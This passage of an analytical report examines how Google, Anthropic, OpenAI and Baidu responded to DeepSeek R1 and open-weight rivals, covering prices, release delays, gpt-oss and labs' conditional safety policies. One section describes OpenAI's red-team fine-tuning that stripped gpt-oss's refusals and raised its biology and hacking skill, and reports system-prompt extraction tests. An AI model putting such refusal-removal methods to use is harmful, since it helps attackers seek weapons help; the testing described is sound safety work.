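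The critics had a stronger case on outside testing. In April, Google didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a "breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. However, Google told TIME that it gave the institute access to 2.5 Pro only after the release.

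The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, which would stop the company from postponing a safety report by calling a model experimental. The lawmakers also asked Google to name its outside testers and publish exact testing times, which would show whether testing periods were getting shorter.

### The rivals Google was watching

Nolan and Kahn suggested that growing competition between big technology companies and a more relaxed attitude to AI safety in Washington might explain the missing card. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that companies felt more pressure to be first and best. Neither she nor the reporters mentioned DeepSeek.

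Google included R1 in the benchmark table on its Gemini model card, alongside OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3. On each of the eight benchmarks for which Google gave an R1 score, at least one of these closed competitors did better than R1. On difficult science questions, for example, Gemini scored 84.0%, Grok 3 80.2% and R1 71.5%. If Google wanted to have the best model, it had more reason to worry about its closed competitors than about R1.

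That still seemed to be the case in 2026. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was aiming to release models faster. The Straits Times' *Google debuts new Gemini Flash while top AI model still delayed* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the rivals Google was struggling to keep up with. Shao (2026) counted four releases in the cheaper Flash series in 106 days, while the new Pro model was repeatedly delayed. Open-weight models may well have encouraged Google to update Flash so often, since low cost is a main attraction of both. But neither the two articles nor Pichai's reported remark attributes the pace to open-weight models.

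Google was publishing its safety documents more promptly by then. Willison found a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's list dates the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to the days those models launched. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes with approval that Google published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for that model, its new flagship. So a faster release schedule didn't force Google to publish late. Mowshowitz still complained that he often couldn't tell what the published scores meant.

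### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. He argued that AI developers continually get more out of the same computing power by improving model designs and using chips more efficiently. In *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, McKay summarises Amodei's view that DeepSeek's gains fitted this trend.

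Amodei also thought people were exaggerating the cost gap between Chinese and American models. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's widely repeated figure of $5.58 million left out earlier research and experiments, as Bank of America analysts pointed out in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Amodei attributed R1's success to its timing. He wrote that the industry was at a "crossover point" where several companies could build good reasoning models, but that this would soon end as they all spent more on training. The companies with the most chips would then pull ahead. He concluded that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China, because an efficient company with few chips would be a much stronger competitor with many.

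Amodei's argument suggests why Anthropic might not have wanted to cut prices. If R1 had caught up only temporarily, the company could keep its revenue and spend it on a better model. This explanation is an inference, because Amodei was arguing about government policy rather than Anthropic's pricing. He also had an interest in export controls, which would slow down one of Anthropic's competitors.

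In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei discussed DeepSeek generating information about biological weapons. Raising this publicly made it harder for Anthropic to justify weaker tests of its own models, but it doesn't show how thorough Anthropic's tests were.

Competition did affect how Amodei thought about launch dates. Anthropic had held back a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he told Wired that this had been costly and was not sustainable. If competitors released more capable models while Anthropic waited, he said, "We're just going to lose and stop existing as a company." In the passage Transformer quoted, he was talking about competitors in general, not specifically open-weight ones. His remark is good evidence that Anthropic felt pressure to release models, but not that R1 changed a particular release date.

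### Anthropic's prices through 2025

Anthropic raised the price of its cheapest line of models a few months before R1. It announced Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October 2024, and customers expected it to cost the same as Claude 3 Haiku, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic's New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*. On 4 November, Anthropic set the price four times higher. It said the new model had beaten Claude 3 Opus, its previous flagship, on many benchmarks, and that the price reflected this "increase in intelligence". TechRadar's *Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive* found the increase easier to accept given the comparison with Opus, which cost far more.

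Neowin pointed out that Claude 3.5 Haiku's input price was nearly seven times that of GPT-4o mini, while OpenAI and Google were undercutting each other. Anthropic told customers who wanted a lower price to use the older Haiku. Willison recorded that Anthropic cut the new model's price by 20% a month later, on 5 December. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists the reduced price.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | 80/20 price |
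|---|---|---|---|---|
| before November 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.45 |
| 4 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.80 |
| 5 December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4.00 | $1.44 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.88 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.12 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $9.00 |

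The December cut came more than six weeks before R1, so R1 didn't cause it. The earlier increase is a clear exception to the claim that open models force closed developers to charge less, because Anthropic quadrupled the price of its cheapest current model when Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2 were both available. At release, R1 cost about 40% less than Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same mix, even though only R1 was a reasoning model.

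Anthropic made a much larger cut in November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the $15 and $75 it had charged for Opus models since Claude 3. By then R1 had been out for ten months and Kimi K2 for four. Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro only six days earlier, so the timing fits competition from a closed model better. But six days is very little time to set the price of a flagship model, and Anthropic may instead have found a cheaper way to run Opus.

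### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1, at the same price as its predecessor, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The newsletter Transformer contrasted Anthropic with Google because Anthropic published system cards with its models. It also noted that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had recently warned that its models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Anthropic published this uncomfortable finding while under pressure from a cheap rival, but R1 could still have led it to shorten its testing.

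Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, so it has no equivalent of Gemma. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines must use another developer's. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

The companies' businesses explain much of the difference between them. Google designs its own AI chips and has a cloud business that rents out computing power and sells access to other companies' models, including Llama. It can earn money when customers run an open model on its servers. Low-priced Flash models and free Gemma weights would suit Google even without competition from DeepSeek.

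Anthropic depends much more on selling access to Claude, and it had an advantage in programming. In the figures Google collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 70.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while R1 solved 49.2%. If each problem takes 100,000 tokens, with the usual 80/20 mix, Claude would cost 54 cents per problem and R1 about 9 cents. If every failure also costs an engineer ten minutes at $60 an hour, Claude's higher success rate saves about $2.10 per problem, far more than the extra 45 cents. The two developers measured their scores with different tools, so the real saving could be smaller. But a customer who made this calculation would have had little reason to leave Anthropic for R1.

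## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a closed developer releases weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman named Chinese open models as one of the reasons, which is better evidence of a response to open rivals than exists for any of OpenAI's price cuts or earlier launches. But OpenAI postponed the launch twice and ran a kind of safety test that critics had accused it of neglecting.

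### The decision to publish weights

Altman answered a Reddit question about releasing model weights on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out and on the day o3-mini launched. He said that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported the phrase. In the full answer, which Willison reproduced, Altman also said that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

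Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI planned to release an open-weight reasoning model in "the coming months" (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). He said the company had been considering such a model for some time and "now it feels important to do" (Silicon UK, *OpenAI To Release Open-Weight AI Model*).

Altman was more explicit in August, when he told journalists that without OpenAI's release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. NDTV quotes him as saying that this was not the only factor but "loomed large". Altman thus attributed the release partly to Chinese rivals, though he had some reason to stress China, because defending American technology is a more appealing motive than protecting market share.

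NDTV lists DeepSeek and Kimi K2 among the models that influenced Altman, while The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge* names only DeepSeek. Kimi K2 can't have prompted the decision to release weights, because Moonshot AI released it more than three months after OpenAI announced its plan.

OpenAI also had other motives. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) around the time of the March announcement that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying completely closed as its lead shrank. These motives overlap with the response to DeepSeek, because R1 had helped shrink that lead. OpenAI might eventually have released weights without R1, but R1 very probably made it decide sooner.

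### Two delays

OpenAI first aimed to release the model in June. On 10 June Altman wrote that it would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted a month later that he had not explained what it was.

OpenAI delayed the launch a second time on 11 July, the week before it was due. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. He added that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated".

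Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on the same day as Altman's post. Gizmodo (2025) reported two rumours about the delay, neither of which OpenAI confirmed. Some people online guessed that OpenAI had postponed its model to avoid an embarrassing comparison with K2, which has nearly a trillion parameters and was good at coding. Yuchen Jin posted that OpenAI had discovered "a big issue just before release".

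Only the timing supports the theory that Kimi K2 caused the delay, and later events don't. When OpenAI launched on 5 August, about three weeks late, K2 was still available and Alibaba had released another strong open model, Qwen 3 Thinking, so the delay had made the comparison harder for OpenAI. OpenAI also didn't respond with a bigger model. The one it released was much smaller than K2, as Jin had described it in July.

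OpenAI could in principle have used the 25 days to train a better model, but there is no sign that it did. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would be just under nine days on 10,000 chips. OpenAI would then have had to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests in the time left.

Some evidence supports Altman's explanation for the delay. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with K2 on biology tests, which it could only have done after K2 came out on 11 July, so at least some safety work took place during the delay. On 17 July, in the week it had originally planned to launch gpt-oss, OpenAI also published the system card for ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it treated as High risk in biology. Since OpenAI was applying its High safeguards to that product, it had good reason to recheck the biology capabilities of a model whose weights it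 was about to release.

Safety was therefore probably a real reason for the second delay, and Jin's "big issue" could have been a safety problem. OpenAI would have given the same public explanation if it had feared comparison with K2, so outsiders cannot rule out that motive, but it explains less of what happened.

### What OpenAI gave away

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at a little over four bits each, so the model fits on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Moonshot AI's licence, has no clause for large hosts.

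OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini on standard tests. It solved 62.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for the original R1, though with different tools.

Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced its best models. Gpt-oss was about as good as o4-mini, the small closed model OpenAI had released in April. Fortune (2025) wrote that the company was not handing over its "crown jewels", since it kept the training data and the methods behind its strongest models. Google had made a similar choice with Gemma. OpenAI lost business when customers moved from o4-mini to gpt-oss, but not when they would otherwise have run R1 or Qwen.

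### Playing the attacker

In March, Altman promised that OpenAI would "do extra work" before the release because attackers can retrain a model once its weights are public, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025).

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, describe trying to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before outsiders could. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They criticise the developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, for estimating misuse by how often the released model refused unsafe requests, because refusal rates are of little use in predicting what an altered copy would do.

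OpenAI considered an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It left out AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because the model was far below the High capability threshold in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and rewarded the model for complying. Refusals dropped to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This result was expected, since hobbyists had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

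For biology, the team then trained the model to research questions with a web browser, using public and private collections of biology problems. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The team trained the hacking version on 264 challenges like those OpenAI had used to test deep research. It had a command line, standard security tools and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

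This testing partly answers the complaint insiders made in April 2025 that OpenAI did too little fine-tuning to test for misuse. OpenAI even tried the method on o4-mini, a closed model, before applying it to gpt-oss. Competition from open models indirectly led OpenAI to do a more demanding test, because it had decided to release weights and its own rules called for such testing for open-weight releases.

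### Results against experts and other models

OpenAI's standard for High is whether a model would help a novice create a biological threat. Nobody can test this directly, so the company used questions on the knowledge and troubleshooting that such a project would need, and compared the models with scientists. The table combines the scientists' scores with the results for the fine-tuned model. R1 here is the version DeepSeek updated in May 2025.

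| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above the experts | no clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (strong experts) | below both | slightly better than R1 |
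| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below the experts | clearly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues also used o3 as a reference, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three tests. These results come from a near-final checkpoint, and in the model card's figures for the released version, o3 was ahead on the multiple-choice test too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the deliberately dangerous version did not reach High.

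That conclusion relied heavily on the model's poor troubleshooting. o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it imperfectly represents real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. Without the test, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why it hadn't rated o3 High, and the comparison with o3 would have been less reassuring.

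OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which is probably the best of the four tests. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then described what goes wrong when someone makes a particular mistake. Twelve experts with doctorates answered the same questions as the models. No model reached the experts' 80th percentile score.

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. gpt-oss failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach. It didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts.

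An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would get someone, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts would be independent if α were 1, while at 0.5 a hundred attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody searching a downloaded program for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before reaching that number.

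OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, but this precaution seems to have achieved little. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues found this slightly reassuring because it suggested that attackers might not gain much by adding biology data back, but they acknowledged that restoring the filtered documents could still make the model more capable.

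The unaltered model refused harmful requests about as well as o4-mini, but was worse at following instructions from the company deploying it. In OpenAI's tests, when users tried to extract hidden instructions, gpt-oss-120b protected those instructions 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. This is a problem for an open model because a business running it on its own servers has none of OpenAI's surrounding safeguards and may depend on those instructions.

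### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and an hour to question the team. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

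METR (2025) published its own account of the review in October. It had read the draft, studied transcripts from the trial with o4-mini and suggested improvements, but it had not tested gpt-oss or assessed whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. Altman's July post and the launch were 16 working days apart, so OpenAI could have made these changes during the delay. But neither organisation has published the dates of the review, and it may have taken place earlier.

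The review improved the tests. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. For example, OpenAI added the training on faulty procedures after METR asked for practice material closer to ProtocolQA.

The unfinished item, which was also the most important, was METR's request for clear criteria for what counts as High, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below some experts on some tests, but not how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold the weights.

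METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a passage about differences between the early draft and the final paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions stayed the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR long after the model's release.

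METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI's threat model left out and that the reviewers were not asked to consider. A biology start-up with more money than the attacker OpenAI assumed could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the new model, which a malicious user could then build on.

SecureBio tested gpt-oss, and the fine-tuned version scored on average about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. This is the only published outside measurement of how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

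### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could reach High and whether it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk and relies on the argument Luke Sernau made in his Google memo. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison with other open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, and wrote that the results contributed to the decision to publish.

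OpenAI's staff first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when those models came out during testing. They found that on most of the tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI attributed this to the two newer models, which had "advanced to a level" where gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier much.

K2 made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify, which is not the effect the July rumour described. SecureBio had finished its analysis before K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking existed, and it had found gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the best open model it tested. OpenAI's own staff ran the later comparisons, in which that lead disappeared. If OpenAI had launched in June as first planned, it would have had to argue that a lead of a few points over R1 was too small to matter. It might well have done so and released the model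 anyway.

The comparison probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss adds beyond existing open-weight models, which strengthens OpenAI's case. The team put a great deal of effort into making gpt-oss more dangerous, but didn't fine-tune its rivals and mostly ran them without a browser. With the same treatment, K2 or Qwen would probably have scored higher.

But the scores don't measure how easy a model is to use, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. K2's weights would take up about 530 gigabytes even if Moonshot AI compressed them as tightly as OpenAI did its own, so they would need at least seven 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. Even if the two models had equal biology scores, a person with one expensive computer could use gpt-oss-120b more easily, and it would be cheaper to retrain. This matters less for the rich attacker in OpenAI's threat model than for an amateur.

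On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three open rivals, even before the extra training. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which was about "most" of its tests. But OpenAI wrote this test because the older ones were imperfect, and it measures the skill that had kept o3 below High, so I would give it more weight than it gets in a simple count of tests.

Judging models by marginal risk also creates a problem that grows with each release. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would mean real danger, and the best open model scores 45. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say it added very little, but the fifth model scores 60. gpt-oss raised the baseline on TroubleshootingBench in this way, and the next developer could compare its model with gpt-oss, as OpenAI compared gpt-oss with K2.

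Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that a developer should also look at absolute risk. OpenAI did so by first asking whether gpt-oss could reach High. A fixed ceiling keeps small steps from adding up to a dangerous release, because each developer has to stop there, however little its own model would add.

The reply is sound, but it works only if the ceiling stays where it is, and METR couldn't find out where OpenAI had set it. The ceiling also binds only the developers who adopt it. If Alibaba or Moonshot AI published a model above High, OpenAI could again argue that its own model would add nothing to what was already available. OpenAI's safety framework already makes some allowance for what rivals release.

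A defender of open releases could answer that the baseline was rising without OpenAI, since Moonshot AI and Alibaba would have released their models that July even if OpenAI had withheld its own. That argument is convincing for K2 but less so for later developers who can build on gpt-oss or cite it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might soon reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

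In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models based on gpt-oss with a narrower purpose, sorting content according to rules the user writes. As of late 2026, it does not seem to have released a stronger general-purpose open-weight model. It may have held back because it feared such a model would reach High, or simply to protect its sales.

### Baidu opens Ernie

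Baidu changed course faster than OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that its Ernie chatbot would become free on 1 April and that it would publish the weights of its next models, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. Li told investors in February that DeepSeek had shown that making the best models open could help more people adopt them.

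Free access was a smaller change than open weights, because Baidu had already made two of its lesser models free to businesses during the price war of May 2024. It made its chatbot free on 16 March, earlier than planned, and published the Ernie 4.5 weights on 30 June as promised. Li's remark makes DeepSeek's influence on the open release about as clear as it is in OpenAI's case. Baidu is not known to have published tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tests, so there is no comparable record of what it checked before releasing the weights.

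## Safety policies that allow for what rivals release

OpenAI had rated gpt-oss below High, the level at which its Preparedness Framework begins to require special safeguards. OpenAI's written rules let it lower those safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without them. Anthropic and Google have related rules, and an open-weight release could trigger any of the three companies' rules.

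### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The rule appeared in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing that version, OpenAI summarized the rule as "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. "High-risk" means High or Critical, the level above High, in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks.

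OpenAI may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

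OpenAI itself judges whether it meets these conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI hasn't specified how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful", or whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival later improved.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any formal adjustment, because the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when it reviews safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this changes a decision. It promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, so the influence might appear in a system card, but OpenAI may shorten or redact what it publishes.

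A rival's release doesn't change the threshold at which OpenAI rates a model High. In biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's 2026 model doesn't alter the baseline. If a similar model is already on the market, OpenAI can require less protection for its own, but it can't rate that model below High for this reason.

### Open-weight rivals under the clause

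OpenAI doesn't treat open-weight competitors separately, but in practice an open release would fit the clause more easily than a closed one. OpenAI lists three ways to stop malicious users: making the model refuse reliably, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to people it trusts. A developer that publishes weights can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and further training can remove the refusals, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. Filtering the training data is the main protection that remains after people download the weights, but it seemed to achieve little for gpt-oss.

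An open-weight model at High capability would therefore almost certainly lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would then restrain it very little, because almost any monitoring is more than an open model has. A closed competitor with good monitoring would set a higher minimum. Because nobody can recall the open model's weights, OpenAI's reason for the adjustment would also never go away.

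### A downloadable model at High in biology

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that seems to reach High in biology, and OpenAI is about to launch a closed model at the same level.

OpenAI could confirm the rival's capability level more easily than a closed model's, because it could download the weights and repeat the fine-tuning and tests it had used on gpt-oss. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the judgement, because OpenAI never gave METR its criteria for High capability.

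The effect on overall risk is harder to establish. Imagine 1,000 people with basic scientific training who want to make a biological weapon. Of these, 100 have the equipment and skill to get real help from the open model. With its full safeguards, OpenAI's model would help 10 people, 5 of whom couldn't have used the open one. If OpenAI dropped its identity checks and most of its monitoring, its model would help 100 people, 50 of whom couldn't have used the open one. The number of people who get help from either model is:

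with full safeguards: 100 + 5 = 105

with weaker safeguards: 100 + 50 = 150

OpenAI could hardly call that 43% increase insignificant, so it would have to keep its safeguards as they are. It might be able to weaken them if cheap hosting services offered the open model to everyone without checks. Nearly all of the 100 could then have used that model anyway, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would barely change the total.

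Even if the overlap were complete, OpenAI would have to compare what the two models can do, not just their ratings, because two models rated High can still differ a lot. If OpenAI's model were much better at biology, people who already had the open one would gain by switching.

If OpenAI decided that the overall risk would stay about the same, it would have to announce the adjustment, and according to its post, it would do so before making the change. It could easily show that it was still more protective than the open developer.

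OpenAI might then let its model answer more of the ordinary biology questions that its filters had been blocking. It could also argue for relaxing the security around its weights, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free. If OpenAI applied the conditions honestly, they would probably allow modest changes like these but would not allow it to remove monitoring.

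### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in 2026 and made its promise to pause training conditional on what other companies do. It had committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment on 24 February in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks.

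The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the same approach. Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
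- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research has probably helped to double the pace of progress. A model that is dangerous only in biology doesn't trigger either promise to delay.

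Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor has a highly capable model with weak safeguards. An open-weight rival at that level would create this situation. Anthropic wants developers of such models to show that the models wouldn't make even users backed by powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that had published its weights could hardly show this. One such release would end both of Anthropic's promises to delay, because Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead and not every competitor would have strong safeguards.

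Anthropic's rules on known biological and chemical weapons are firmer than OpenAI's. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections or stronger ones, including filters that block dangerous requests, whatever other companies do. In the example of the downloadable model, it would have to rewrite its policy before relaxing these protections.

Anthropic can still use a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to continue. If it judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it may argue that its own models add relatively little. It must then publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. OpenAI's board can overturn an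 adjustment but doesn't have to approve it. But OpenAI must conclude that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, while Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risk.

### Google's comparison with other public models

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a comparison with other public models in the normal decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, rather than in a separate adjustment clause. When a model reaches one of Google's thresholds for misuse, such as helping with a biological attack, the company considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

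Google applies the same reasoning to security. It recommends a level of protection against theft for models at each threshold, but may accept less if other public models have similar abilities and weaker security. Published weights have no protection against theft, so any open model with similar abilities would meet this condition. Google may also accept less security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. This would let Google, which already publishes the weights of its Gemma models, do the same with a dangerous model.

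Google sets fewer conditions than OpenAI. It doesn't promise to announce that a competitor's model influenced its decision, and although its example involves a rival with less effective safeguards, it has no general rule that its own must be better than the rival's. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, describes the April 2026 version as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

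Google's safety policy limits how far the company can take rivals' releases into account. Like OpenAI, Google measures danger against a fixed baseline. Google's is a world without generative AI, so competitors' releases don't change its thresholds for misuse. The factors it lists for release decisions about systems that can speed up AI research also don't include other companies' models.

### What the rules mean for testing

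None of the three companies allows itself to skip tests of dangerous capabilities because of a rival. OpenAI requires automated tests before every launch that its framework covers. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first outside release, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Anthropic must include test results in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

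A rival's release could still shorten testing indirectly if it led OpenAI to require fewer safeguards. OpenAI also has to check before launch that its safeguards work, for example by having people try to get past the refusals or open new accounts after a ban, so with fewer safeguards it would have less to check.

None of the three policies sets a minimum time for testing a model before launch. As long as a company runs the required tests, it can cut the time from weeks to days without invoking any exception for rivals' releases. Insiders complained about this kind of cut in the testing of o3. In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its timetable for assessments, requiring one after every six months of improvements made since a model's initial training, instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it didn't mention competitors.

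### The dispute over conditional safeguards

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Google similarly writes that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

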